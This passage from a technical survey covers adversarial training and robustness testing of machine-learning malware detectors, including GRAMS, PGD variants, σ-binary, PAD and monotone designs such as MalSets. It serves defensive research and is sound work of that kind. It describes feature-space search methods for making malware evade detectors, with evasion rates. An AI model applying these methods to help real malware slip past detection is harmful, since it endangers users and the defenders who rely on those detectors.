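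Huang and colleagues took malware altered by each detector's own search and counted the altered versions close to the decision boundary. They found one for rFGSM, around three for BGA and around seven for dFGSM. For BCA, altered versions lay inside regions that the detector labels benign with medium to high confidence. This is the only one of the four methods of comparison that reproduces the full ranking. They conclude that robustness is more closely associated with the position of the boundary than with the shape of the loss landscape.

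The counts are small and approximate, and the people who made them knew the expected order. Each cell's vector blends many programs, so the colours show how the detector behaves between the binary points it will actually receive. The map also reduces 22,761 dimensions to two, so a program that appears far from the boundary may need only a few added imports to evade detection.

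## Stronger searches as the inner step: flipping many bits at once

Min-max training can only correct the weaknesses that its search finds, and the 2018 searches missed many. Verwer and colleagues developed a stronger search, GRAMS (greedy random accelerated multi-bit search), which won a 2019 competition on robust malware detection. Like BGA and BCA, it moves only between binary vectors, but it adjusts how many bits it flips based on whether the loss rose.

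Verwer and colleagues objected that the gradient-sign methods increase the loss at fractional points, where it can be a poor guide to the loss after rounding. The four-feature detector is an example of this. They also objected that one-bit searches, which avoid this problem, improve slowly when there are 22,761 features and a good version may need hundreds of flips.

Trying flips without a gradient would be even slower. For a program with 100 imports, testing every pair of additions would take about 257 million forward passes. GRAMS therefore uses the gradient to choose which flips to try and the actual loss to decide whether to keep them.

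### How GRAMS chooses the number of flips

For a single malware sample, the basic version works as follows:

1. Start at the malware sample $x$, record it as the best version and set $k$, the number of flips, to 8.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current version and set the entries of all original imports to zero.
3. Take the $k$ remaining entries with the largest absolute values. Add the feature if its entry is positive and remove it if the entry is negative.
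4. Compute the loss of the resulting version.
5. If the loss is higher than that of the best version so far, record the new version, move to it and double $k$. Otherwise, stay at the current version and halve $k$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until $k$ falls below 1.

Doubling the number of flips after each improvement lets the search change many bits in a few steps. Five improvements in a row flip 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 bits, or 248 in total, which would take BCA 248 steps. If every later attempt fails, the search tries 256 flips, then 128, and so on down to 1, and stops after nine failures. A failed attempt leaves the feature vector unchanged, so an implementation can reuse the gradient and needs only a forward pass for each smaller attempt.

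Step 2 also removes the fault that makes BCA stall, because an original import can no longer take the place of a useful addition.

The halving helps on the small detector that made BGA alternate between two versions for all 50 steps. On that detector, adding one benign-looking feature takes the score below 0, so the malware evades detection, but adding two or three does not. The search starts at (1,0,0,0), with a score of 1.0. If it settles ties in favour of the lowest-numbered feature and clips entries to between 0 and 1, it proceeds like this:

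| Step | $k$ | Version tried | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | (1,1,1,1) | 3.4 | rejects it |
| 2 | 4 | (1,1,1,1) | 3.4 | rejects it |
| 3 | 2 | (1,1,1,0) | 0.6 | moves there |
| 4 | 4 | (1,0,0,0) | 1.0 | rejects it |
| 5 | 2 | (1,0,0,0) | 1.0 | rejects it |
| 6 | 1 | (1,0,1,0) | −0.2 | moves there |
| 7 | 2 | (1,1,1,0) | 0.6 | rejects it |
| 8 | 1 | (1,1,1,0) | 0.6 | rejects it and stops |

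GRAMS first adds all three features at once, the same mistake BGA makes. But it then rejects the result and tries adding fewer, and at step 6 it reaches a version that evades detection.

The search may not end at a local maximum, because it stops when the top-ranked flip fails to raise the loss, even though a lower-ranked flip might still raise it. It also never accepts a lower loss, so unlike BCA, it cannot pass through a worse version to reach a better one.

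Ranking by absolute value causes another problem if an implementation follows the pseudocode literally. An absent feature with a large negative derivative would take one of the $k$ places, although the search cannot remove a feature that is already absent. If that feature ranks first when $k = 1$, the last attempt changes nothing and the search stops early. Verwer and colleagues state that GRAMS always makes $k$ valid flips, so their code may handle this case differently. An implementation can avoid the problem by leaving out the original imports and ranking the other features by $a_j$, the estimated gain that BGA and BCA use.

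### One value of k for a whole batch

GRAMS searches for altered versions of eight programs at once because neural-network software processes a batch far more efficiently than one program at a time. All eight share one value of $k$, which doubles if any of them improves, so a program that needs a small change may not get it until the others stop improving.

To limit the damage, GRAMS records the best version of each program separately and returns these versions together at the end, even if they come from different steps.

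In the description, only the programs that improved move, but in the pseudocode the whole batch moves, so some programs continue from a version with a lower loss than before. Each program's best version so far stays recorded, but the rest of the search starts from a worse one. Giving each program its own $k$ and moving it only when its own loss rises would fix both problems, though the code would be slightly more complicated.

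### Random jumps and benign starting points

Verwer and colleagues call the basic version topk. It is deterministic, so its output for a given sample changes only when the detector changes. They also built two variants that keep searching after topk would stop.

After topk stops, **topk+** makes random jumps. For each jump, it multiplies every gradient entry by a random number, which reshuffles the ranking, and flips between 1 and 20 of the top entries. When ten jumps in a row have improved no program in the batch, it runs topk once more from the best versions found. Repeating the whole process raised the loss too little to justify the extra time.

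**topkr** restarts the search from other points. Starting from the malware with randomly chosen additions gave poor results, so Verwer and colleagues drew the starting points from a simple model of benign software. The model sets each feature to 1 with probability equal to the share of benign training programs that have it. They drew 20,000 vectors and kept the 3,800 that at least three of five adversarially trained detectors labelled benign. For each batch, topkr runs topk once from the malware and ten times from these vectors, then returns the best version of each program.

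These starting points are much closer to real software than the heavily padded random starts in ALFA-group's code. However, the model treats features as independent, while real programs often import related functions together. The filter also requires five robust detectors before training begins. Eleven searches per batch take far longer than one. On a 16-core processor without a graphics card, topkr training completed 30 epochs, compared with 50 for the other methods.

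### Did the stronger searches train better detectors?

Verwer and colleagues trained five detectors, one with each GRAMS variant, one with rFGSM and one with BGA, then attacked them all. Each row of the table gives one detector's evasion rates in percent, and the last column gives its F1 score on unaltered programs.

| Trained with | Unaltered | rFGSM | topk | topk+ | topkr | F1, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
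| rFGSM | 7.2 | 8.0 | 42.4 | 63.6 | 61.7 | 0.922 |
| BGA | 6.3 | 19.9 | 53.8 | 62.9 | 90.8 | 0.911 |
| topk | 5.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 22.2 | 0.919 |
| topk+ | 8.1 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 16.0 | 0.907 |
| topkr | 16.3 | 16.4 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.2 | 0.890 |

The GRAMS variants are stronger attacks than rFGSM. rFGSM evades the detector trained against it only 8.0% of the time, but topk+ evades the same detector 63.6% of the time. The BGA-trained detector does even worse, with topkr evading it 90.8% of the time.

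Training with GRAMS also produced more robust detectors. The highest evasion rate was 22.2% for topk training, 16.0% for topk+ and 18.2% for topkr. Even topk, which has neither jumps nor restarts, cut the highest evasion rate to about a third of that for rFGSM training, with almost the same F1 score on unaltered programs.

It is less clear whether topkr, the most compute-intensive search, trained a better detector than topk+. The topkr-trained detector catches more malware in the worst case, but it misses 16.3% of unaltered malware. The strongest attack raises that miss rate by only 1.9 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for the topk+-trained detector.

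The two detectors also raise different numbers of false alarms. If a test uses as many benign programs as malicious ones, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{1 + T + P},$$

where $T$ is the share of malware detected and $P$ is the share of benign programs flagged. The published figures then imply that $P$ is about 8.5% for rFGSM training, 12% for BGA, 11% for both topk and topk+, and 4.5% for topkr. Each detector's $P$ is nearly the same whichever attack the calculation uses, which supports the assumption of equal numbers.

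The topkr-trained detector therefore flags less than half as many benign programs as the topk+-trained one. If its threshold were lowered until both had the same false alarm rate, it would catch more malware and might be the more robust of the two. The 2018 detector trained with the greedy method also had few false alarms and many misses. The shorter training may also explain some of topkr's misses.

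All of these tests favour the GRAMS-trained detectors to some extent, because three of the four attacks closely resemble the searches used to train them. The topkr-trained detector faced nothing stronger than its own training attack. The topk+-trained detector that Verwer and colleagues entered in the competition, after longer training, provides a useful outside check. It missed 8.0% of unaltered malware and 9.7% under the greedy method. In 2018, the greedy method had raised evasion of the rFGSM-trained detector from 5.7% to 35.0%. As in 2018, there are no repeated runs, so small differences between the three variants mean little.

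### A misprinted row in the competition results

In the competition's evasion table, the row for the rFGSM-trained detector almost repeats the row for AME-AT, another team's defence based on a mixture of networks. This is apparently a copying error, and it makes rFGSM training look better than it was, because the F1 scores show that the repeated rates belong to AME-AT.

Both rows give an evasion rate of 44.3% under the submitted GRAMS attack. By the formula above, this corresponds to an F1 score of about 0.67, which is AME-AT's published score. The rFGSM-trained detector scored 0.519, which implies that about 61% of the malware evaded it. That is very close to the 61.7% in the local table for topkr, the variant Verwer and colleagues submitted as their attack. Only the last rate in the row, 27.6%, fits the rFGSM-trained detector's F1 score, so the rest of the row is best ignored.

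### Projected gradient steps under several norms

Another line of work kept the fractional points but changed the direction of each step. In *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) adapted projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step method used on images, to Android malware detectors with 10,000 binary features. Their search can remove some features as well as add them, because Android developers can hide certain function calls without changing what the app does.

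Because the raw gradient can be too small to move the search, PGD replaces the gradient $g$ with a direction $e$ of length 1 that raises the loss fastest, which means maximizing $g^\top e$ subject to $\lVert e \rVert_p = 1$. The answer depends on how the norm measures length:

| Norm | Direction of the step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | the sign of the largest absolute entry, zero elsewhere | moves one feature |
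| $\ell_2$ | $g / \lVert g \rVert_2$ | moves each feature in proportion to its derivative |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\mathrm{sgn}(g)$ | moves every feature with a nonzero derivative equally |

After the last step, the search rounds to the nearest permitted binary vector. Two of these methods closely resemble searches from 2018. Li and colleagues note that the $\ell_1$ version becomes BCA if it is only allowed to add features. With the same restriction, the $\ell_\infty$ version is essentially dFGSM with a threshold of 0.5.

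The $\ell_2$ version lies between them because its step adapts to the gradient. With 10,000 equal derivatives and a step size of 1, each feature moves by 0.01. If only one feature has a nonzero derivative, it moves from 0 to 1 in one step.

For training, Li and colleagues chose a fourth version that uses Adam, an optimizer normally applied to a network's weights. Adam keeps running averages of each derivative and its square, so a feature moves by almost the full step size while its derivative keeps the same sign, and by less when the sign fluctuates. The inner search took 100 steps of 0.02. They trained on both the original and the altered version of each sample, whereas SLEIPNIR replaces the original with the altered version.

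Deqiang Li also led *PAD* (2023), in which the team trained similar detectors with 50 steps of the $\ell_\infty$ version. They call this method rFGSM, but unlike the 2018 method, it can remove features. The next table gives the evasion rates in percent for both sets of experiments. Drebin and Malscan are collections of Android apps.

| Attack | Adam training, Drebin | $\ell_\infty$ training, Drebin | $\ell_\infty$ training, Malscan |
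|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 9.6 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 6.4 | 10.3 | 36.1 |
| PGD, $\ell_1$ | 30.5 | 55.5 | 94.0 |
| BCA | 38.9 | 52.3 | 91.0 |
| Greedy | 39.3 | 52.0 | 90.9 |
| BGA | 3.0 | 4.5 | 89.0 |

Every detector resists the kind of step it trained with. For example, the Adam-trained detector misses 4.9% of malware under the Adam attack. Attacks that change one feature at a time are far more effective. Li and colleagues explain that these attacks succeed with a few changes, and that a search that changes many features at once is unlikely to produce such examples during training. This can't be the whole explanation, because BGA, which can add many features per step, evades the Malscan detector 89.0% of the time but the Drebin detector only 4.5%.

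BCA and the greedy method perform almost identically here. In the 2018 experiment, the greedy method was far stronger against the naturally trained detector. Both papers describe a BCA that only turns 0s into 1s, so it cannot waste a step on a feature the malware already has. This is further evidence that BCA's weak results in 2018 came from stalling.

The 2020 results do not show whether Adam is a better inner search than the alternatives, because Li and colleagues trained no detector with another search over the same set of changes. On Drebin, the Adam-trained detector is more robust to one-feature attacks than the $\ell_\infty$-trained one, but the two also differ in network, number of steps and training loss. Adam training raised the share of benign apps flagged from 0.3% to 1.8%, while the share of unaltered malware missed fell from 3.7% to 3.2%.

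Li and colleagues also reduced evasion without changing the search, by adding a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a program from an altered copy. Evasion under the greedy method fell from 39.3% to 18.9%.

*PAD* compares inner searches more closely. Using the strongest of the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ results for each sample, instead of $\ell_\infty$ alone, cut evasion under BCA from 52.3% to 12.4% on Drebin and from 91.0% to 23.0% on Malscan. False alarms rose from 5.5% to 8.8% on Malscan but fell slightly on Drebin, so extra false alarms cannot explain the improvement on Drebin.

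### A search with a guarantee

None of the searches so far comes with a bound on how far its result may fall short of the worst version. Li and colleagues obtained one in *PAD* by adding a second network that gives each program an alarm score for looking altered. The search has to raise the detector's loss while keeping this score low, so it maximizes

$$J = L - \lambda\psi,$$

where $\psi$ is the alarm score and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The second network makes $\psi$ a convex function of the features. If $\lambda$ is large enough and the detector is smooth, $J$ is concave, which means that it has no inferior local maxima to trap the search.

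Under these conditions, the result $x'$ after $T$ steps satisfies

$$\frac{J(x^*) - J(x')}{J(x^*) - J(x)} \le \exp\left(-\frac{T}{d}\,c\right),$$

where $x^*$ is the best possible version, $d$ is the number of features and $c$ depends on the curvature of the two networks. The left side is the share of the possible gain that the search has missed.

The bound is very weak at realistic settings. Since $c$ is at most 1 by definition, the right side is at least 0.995 with 10,000 features and 50 steps. The theorem then guarantees at most 0.5% of the possible gain, and guaranteeing half would take at least 6,900 steps. The conditions also may not hold, because Li and colleagues still found directions in which $J$ was not concave when they measured the curvature on Malscan. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its test results.

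### Searches from 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent search over binary features is σ-binary, which Jafari and Shameli-Sendi introduced in 2025. Nobody has yet reported using it as an inner maximizer. It looks for the smallest set of changes that evades the detector, and the quantity it minimizes includes a smooth approximation of the number of changed features. It also applies prioritized rounding during the search, not only at the end, so it can find a good binary version even if later steps move away from it.

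To be used in training, σ-binary would have to maximize the loss instead of minimizing the number of flipped bits, and run for far fewer iterations. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi allowed 10,000 iterations per attack, 200 times as many as the 2018 inner maximizers used.

In the same year, Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues adapted free adversarial training, which instead uses a weaker search that takes less compute. They did not compare it with a full inner search, so how much robustness is lost to the weaker search is unknown.

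A third option is to generate the altered malware before training begins. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes training both with PGD, which searches again for every batch, and with altered programs prepared in advance. MalGuise, an attack based on Monte Carlo tree search, produces these programs by modifying the malware files themselves. Training uses the features of the files that evaded the undefended detector. Whether a file evades depends on the detection threshold, so the attack runs at three thresholds, and the combined results form a larger, more varied training set.

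Preparing the files in advance makes a slow attack on real programs practical, and it avoids training on feature vectors that no working program could have. But the set stays fixed while the detector changes. It contains versions that fooled the detector before adversarial training, so it can't expose weaknesses that appear as the detector learns. GRAMS and PGD instead search at every step for changes that fool the current detector.

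## Testing the robustness that training confers

An attack may fail to find an evading version of a malware sample even when one exists, so every measured evasion rate is a lower bound on the true rate. The GRAMS attacks raised this bound sharply for rFGSM-trained detectors, and later attacks have raised it further.

### What a sound test includes

The test should allow the same changes as the attacks used in training. If a detector trained only against additions is tested against a mix of additions and removals, a high evasion rate could mean that training failed to protect against additions or that the attacker used removals, which training did not cover. Running addition-only attacks separately from those that include removals separates these two explanations.

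As in validation, the attacks should differ from the training search. A good mix includes one attack that makes few changes, one that adds many features and one that does not use the detector's gradient. A sample counts as evading if the detector misses the original or any version that the attacks produce.

The test should also cover several feature budgets, where a budget is the largest number of features that the attacker may change. One efficient method is an attack that looks for the fewest changes that evade the detector. If $d(x)$ is the number it needs for sample $x$, then the evasion rate at budget $b$ is

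$$E(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[d(x_i) \le b],$$

so a single run gives the rate at every budget. A search that maximizes the loss cannot do this. If dFGSM evades a detector by adding 11,000 imports, the result reveals nothing about an attacker who adds ten.

The rate with no limit on additions matters most, because min-max training over $S(x)$ is meant to give robustness to any number of them. An attacker also has little reason to stop early. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that the victim never looks at a program's binary content, so large changes matter little to the attacker if the program still works. The rates under small limits show how much extra effort training forces on the attacker, which is useful if another defence would detect thousands of unused imports.

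Finally, the attack needs more steps than the search used in training. A practical approach is to keep doubling the number of steps until the evasion rate stops rising. A trial run on a naturally trained detector shows whether the attack works, as it does for an inner maximizer.

### An early comparison on Android apps

Podschwadt and Takabi ran one of the first independent tests of the 2018 methods, using two sets of Android apps. For the large Drebin collection, they kept only the 500 features with the strongest statistical link to the labels. The other set had 398 apps, half of them malicious, described by 330 permission-based features.

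Against naturally trained detectors, dFGSM and rFGSM had the same evasion rates, 15.0% on Drebin and 100% on the permission set. A likely reason is that few features ended between 0 and 1, so the rounding threshold hardly mattered. Both methods changed an average of 7.16 features per app on Drebin, which fits this explanation. In the 2018 results, the two methods also tied on the naturally trained detector and differed only on adversarially trained ones.

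The low rate on Drebin may come from the choice of features. Podschwadt and Takabi suggest that selecting 500 features left fewer useful changes for the attacks to make. The greedy method could add up to 25 features but added only 1.89 on average and reached a rate of 32.8%, so it may have run out of useful features to add.

BGA's result is harder to explain. In 2018 it evaded the naturally trained detector 99.7% of the time, but here it did not raise the miss rate above that for unaltered malware, which was 5.6% on Drebin and 11.7% on the permission set. On the permission set, dFGSM and the greedy method both reached 100% evasion, so additions that evade the detector did exist.

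BGA may have stalled because there were so few features, which means each feature the malware already has can raise the threshold more. If 20 such features have equally large gradient entries and the rest are negligible, the threshold is 3% of that size with 22,761 features but 25% with 330. At 25%, many useful additions could fall below the threshold. The code apparently worked, because BGA reached 100% on a second network with the same architecture, trained on the first network's softened outputs.

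Podschwadt and Takabi then trained a detector with dFGSM. The table gives evasion rates in percent for the permission set.

| Attack | Permitted changes | Natural training | dFGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 11.7 | 2.7 |
| dFGSM | additions | 100.0 | 7.8 |
| rFGSM | additions | 100.0 | 7.8 |
| BGA | additions | 11.7 | 3.9 |
| BCA | additions | 13.7 | 3.9 |
| Greedy | additions | 100.0 | 27.5 |
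| MalGAN | additions | 77.1 | 62.5 |
| Remove the most suspicious feature, repeatedly | removals | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Alternate removals and additions | both | 100.0 | 25.5 |

Training cut evasion from 100% to 7.8% under dFGSM, and to 27.5% under the greedy method, which was not used in training. These are large gains, but the test set was tiny. Most of the rates fit a test set with 51 malicious apps, so 7.8% would be four apps and 27.5% would be 14. The 27.5% figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

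MalGAN evades the trained detector much more often, 62.5% of the time, under the same addition-only rule. It does so even though it learns its changes against a separate detector and never uses the tested detector's gradient. When such an attack does far better than dFGSM, the low evasion rate for dFGSM mostly reflects the evasive changes that dFGSM misses.

Removing suspicious features still succeeded every time, which is unsurprising after addition-only training. Alternating removals and additions succeeded only 25.5% of the time. But an attacker who can do both can choose to make only removals, so the true success rate is 100% if the number of removals is the same. The lower figure comes from a poor search and is not evidence of robustness.

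### Results at different budgets

The 2025 evaluation by Jafari and Shameli-Sendi comes much closer to a sound test. They attacked eight detectors on Malscan, a collection of 23,196 Android apps, using 10,000 binary features. Each attack ran for 10,000 iterations with full knowledge of the detector, and they tuned the attack's settings for each detector.

Their main attack, σ-binary, tries to evade detection with as few changes as possible. A count of changed features has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces it with

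$$\tilde{d}(\delta) = \sum_{j} \frac{\delta_j^2}{\delta_j^2 + \sigma},$$

where $\delta_j$ is how far feature $j$ has moved and $\sigma$ is a small positive constant. With $\sigma = 0.01$, for example, a feature that has moved by 0.5 counts as 0.96 of a change, while one that has moved by 0.01 counts as only 0.01. Minimizing this sum pushes most features back to their original values. Once the search settles, it varies how far past the decision boundary it aims, because the best fractional point may not round to the best binary one.

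The table gives success rates in percent for σ-binary. The last column is the median number of changes among successful attacks.

| Detector | Benign apps flagged | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No budget | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training | 3.1 | 94.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4 |
| Four detectors with a separate alarm | 4.3–10.6 | 91.2–97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4 |
| rFGSM training | 6.5 | 51.4 | 92.0 | 99.5 | 10 |
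| Training on a mixture of attacks | 9.6 | 23.3 | 65.2 | 96.6 | 30 |
| PAD with adversarial training | 10.4 | 36.3 | 89.8 | 94.6 | 13 |

The four detectors in the second row leave the malware classifier unchanged and add a component that flags inputs that look altered. They do no better than natural training against an attacker who knows about this component. Training with rFGSM helps when the attacker can make only a few changes. It cuts the attack's success rate at ten changes from 94.8% to 51.4% and raises the median number of changes from 4 to 10. With no limit on the number of changes, however, the attack succeeds 99.45% of the time.

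Training on a mixture of attacks keeps the strongest result from several searches. Compared with rFGSM training, it more than halves the attack success rate when the attacker is limited to ten changes, but the detector also flags more benign apps. It hardly lowers the success rate of an attacker who can add any number of features, and every detector in the table is close to useless against such an attacker.

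Jafari and Shameli-Sendi give no training settings for the rFGSM detector and do not say whether the attacks could remove features. Removal seems possible, because their rounding procedure can set a feature to 0 and their method for turning altered vectors back into apps comes partly from *PAD*, whose attacks can remove some features. Part of the 99.45% may therefore come from changes that the 2018 training never covered. They also report attacking 3,104 malicious test apps, although a 20% split of the collection's 11,583 malicious apps would give about 2,300.

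Measured robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack. Li and colleagues reported that PAD with adversarial training kept its accuracy above 83.45% under 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on perturbation size, so each attack succeeded less than 17% of the time. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi reported success rates against the same defence of 75.5% with an ordinary $\ell_\infty$ gradient attack and 94.6% with σ-binary. They may have trained their own copy of the detector, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

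PAD also shows that a test can greatly overestimate a detector's robustness if it attacks only one component. When σ-binary attacked only PAD's malware classifier, it fooled the classifier every time, but PAD's alarm network caught all but 3.3% of the altered apps. When the attack also accounted for the alarm, 94.6% got through.

### How rounding changes the result

Two tests of the same attack on the same detector can give different results because they round the fractional points differently. dFGSM and rFGSM round each feature separately, using fixed and random thresholds respectively, without checking how the detector responds to the combination. Prioritized rounding runs the detector after each change and stops once the program evades detection. It ignores features that moved less than a small threshold, and an addition-only test would also skip every feature that the attack lowered.

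On the four-feature detector, dFGSM rounded three tied entries up together and missed the evading version. Prioritized rounding is better than a fixed threshold, but its result still depends on the order of the features. If it settles ties in favour of the lowest-numbered feature, it adds $x_2$, finds that the program now evades and stops. If it starts with $x_3$ or $x_4$, it misses the evading version because each further addition raises the score.

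The table gives success rates in percent, with no budget, for the two attacks on which Jafari and Shameli-Sendi compared the rounding methods. The σ-zero attack is designed to change few features, while Carlini–Wagner (CW) tends to spread small changes over many.

| Detector | σ-zero, prioritized | σ-zero, next best | CW, prioritized | CW, next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training | 100.0 | 94.9 | 100.0 | 49.5 |
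| rFGSM training | 86.0 | 78.6 | 68.4 | 26.1 |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | 92.6 | 81.3 | 65.4 | 37.2 |
| PAD with adversarial training | 79.6 | 69.9 | 36.8 | 8.3 |

Rounding affects CW far more than σ-zero because a fixed threshold of 0.5 cancels a change of 0.1. With the cruder rounding, even the naturally trained detector seems to withstand half the attacks.

Rounding can also change which detector appears more robust. CW with cruder rounding evades the rFGSM-trained detector less often than the detector trained on a mixture of attacks (26.1% against 37.2%). With prioritized rounding, the order reverses, though by only three percentage points. Even the best rounding cannot make up for a poor fractional point, since σ-binary evaded the rFGSM-trained detector more often than either attack in the table.

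### Detectors that additions cannot fool

Another approach avoids the search altogether. A detector is monotone if adding a feature can never lower its malware score. For such a detector, the original malware already has the highest loss in its allowed set:

$$\max_{\bar{x} \in S(x)} L(\theta, \bar{x}, 1) = L(\theta, x, 1).$$

Min-max training then reduces to natural training with constrained parameters and needs no inner maximizer. The evasion rate under any addition-only attack equals the miss rate on unaltered malware, regardless of the attack budget.

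The simplest way to build a monotone network is to require every weight to be zero or positive. A hidden ReLU unit computes $\max(0, \sum_j w_j x_j + b)$. If no $w_j$ is negative, turning a 0 into a 1 cannot lower the unit's output, even when $b$ is negative. The same holds in every later layer, so the final score cannot fall.

The drawback is that the detector can no longer use a feature as evidence that a program is benign. In the four-feature example, the negative weights on $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ would have to rise to at least 0. A benign program that imports $x_1$ along with several typical benign functions would then score at least as high as malware that imports only $x_1$.

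Two teams entered non-negative networks in the 2019 competition that Verwer and colleagues describe. The larger network, NNNN, missed 5.4% of malware, whether it was unaltered or modified by rFGSM, BGA or the greedy method, and its F1 score was 0.883 in all four tests. The smaller one, NNWC, missed 10.8% in each test, with an F1 score of 0.880. The attacks submitted by other teams, who could not see the detectors, made malware easier to catch. Under the GRAMS attack, NNNN's miss rate fell to 2.0%.

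NNNN and the GRAMS-trained detector tied for first place among the defences. Their F1 scores on unaltered programs were close, at 0.883 and 0.905 respectively, but if the test used equal numbers of benign and malicious programs, these scores imply that NNNN flagged about 20% of benign programs and the GRAMS-trained detector about 11%. Part of NNNN's low miss rate therefore comes from flagging more programs, both benign and malicious.

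Adversarial training did better on both measures than the smaller network with the guarantee, NNWC. By the same calculation, NNWC flagged about 13.5% of benign programs. It missed 10.8% of malware, compared with 9.7% for the GRAMS-trained detector under the strongest of the three attacks. However, a stronger attack could still raise the GRAMS-trained detector's miss rate, while no addition-only attack can raise NNWC's.

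### The guarantee depends on the features

A monotone classifier is robust only if the attacker cannot lower any of its inputs. Import indicators meet this condition under the addition-only rule, but many other features do not. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a histogram that records the proportion of each byte in a file's readable text. An attacker can lower one byte's proportion without deleting any text by adding text made of other bytes.

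They also argue the converse, that any robust detector amounts to a monotone classifier on suitably re-encoded features. Their proof assumes that permitted changes never lower the detector's score, but their definition of robustness requires only that a malicious label never becomes benign. The result does hold for the label itself. Permitted changes can switch a robust detector's label only from benign to malicious, so the label could serve as a single monotone feature. This does not show how to find good features, but it means that requiring monotonicity does not in principle exclude any robust detector.

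A test of the idea on Windows programs used 40 features that are hard for an attacker to reduce, such as the number of imported functions. It compared them with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features that includes histograms. Eight gradient-free attacks ran for up to 60 seconds each on 200 malware samples that the detector had caught. The AUC in the table is the probability that a random malicious program scores higher than a random benign one, and robustness is the share of samples that no attack caused the detector to classify as benign.

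| Detector | AUC, 40 features | Robustness, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Robustness, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

On EMBER, the monotone detectors lost accuracy and were slightly less robust than the ordinary ones. On the 40 features, they resisted every attack but lost a lot of accuracy. The ordinary network also resisted every attack on these features, so the test was too weak to show the practical value of the guarantee. An attacker with access to gradients and more time might well have exposed a difference in robustness between the two.

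Gimenez and colleagues also built ERDALT, which learns more suitable features from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace a call to CreateFile with one to CreateFileEx. This lowers the count of CreateFile calls, so that count is unsafe for a monotone classifier, but the sum of the two counts does not change. ERDALT places a linear layer in front of a monotone network and trains the layer so that no known change to the features lowers any of its outputs. Because the layer is linear, the effects of several changes add up, so no sequence of known changes can lower the score.

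On EMBER, ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% and a robustness of 96.0%. Adversarial training of boosted trees gave similar robustness and a higher AUC of 97.6%. Combining ERDALT with adversarial training stopped every attack but reduced the AUC to 85.5%. ERDALT's guarantee covers only changes that appear in the training examples. This makes it more flexible than a strictly monotone detector, but it can still fail against a new kind of change.

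### Reducing the cost of monotonicity

Restricting a network to positive weights can make it harder to separate malware from benign programs, partly because an ordinary network's first layer adds up a list of learned weights for each feature present. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, show that negative weights let added benign features cancel malicious evidence, but that without negative weights, many weak signals can add up to a strong one. For example, if one malicious import contributes 3 to the score and each harmless import contributes 0.1, a benign program with 40 harmless imports scores higher than malware with only the malicious import.

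Their detector, MalSets, takes the maximum instead of the sum:

1. A fixed text encoder turns the name of each feature into a list of 3,072 numbers.
2. A small network turns each list into 200 values that are zero or positive. It processes every feature separately, and its weights can have any sign.
3. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps the largest value found among all the program's features.
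4. A final layer with positive weights combines the 200 maxima into a malware score.

Adding features can only raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, and the final layer never lowers the score when a maximum rises. The detector is therefore monotone, even though most of its weights are unrestricted. In the example above, the 40 harmless imports now contribute 0.1 in total, while the malicious import contributes 3. The text encoder also lets the detector use feature names that did not appear in training.

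Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on Android apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, with 400 newly labelled apps for retraining each month. The attacks inserted up to 100 code fragments from benign apps. The table gives results in percent. Evasion rates are for the strongest attack, in which the attacker knows the detector's parameters.

| Detector | F1, unaltered apps | Evasion rate |
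|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 37.5 | 100.0 |
| Same network, only the output layer non-negative | 17.5 | 100.0 |
| Same network, all weights non-negative | 13.1 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 38.1 | 100.0 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 0.0 |
| MalSets design without the monotone final layer | 48.1 | 96.5 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0.0 |

All the F1 scores are low, partly because only about a tenth of the apps were malicious and the apps changed over the test period. The comparison between rows is more informative. Making only the output layer non-negative lowered the F1 score by 20 points and stopped no attacks, because additions could still lower the values that reached that layer. Restricting all the weights stopped every attack but reduced the F1 score to 13.1%.

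MalSets stopped every attack and scored about as well on unaltered apps as the ordinary network. But the guarantee lowered its score, since the same design without the monotone final layer scored 9.7 points higher. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a monotone detector must score a benign app at least as high as any malicious app whose features it contains. Herzog and colleagues report that this overlap affects 32% of malware with a fixed list of 10,000 features but only 3% when the detector can read every feature name.

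They also tested what happens when altered malware enters the monthly retraining, which is a limited form of adversarial training. Evasion of the design without the monotone final layer fell from 96.5% to 24.5%, and that design's F1 score under attack was 36.7%, slightly below the 38.4% for MalSets. When the attacker kept altering each app until its benign score was too high for it to be selected for labelling, the design's F1 score fell to 30.3%, while MalSets stayed at 38.4%. Both tests used the attack that had supplied the retraining examples, so a different attack might have widened the gap.

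This comparison does not cover min-max training with a search at every step, and nobody has yet tested MalSets on Windows import lists. The proof carries over because an import list is also a set of named features, but the accuracy may not. The proof also assumes that training is sound. Even with monotonicity, an attacker who can add malicious-looking features to benign training apps could teach the detector to ignore those features.
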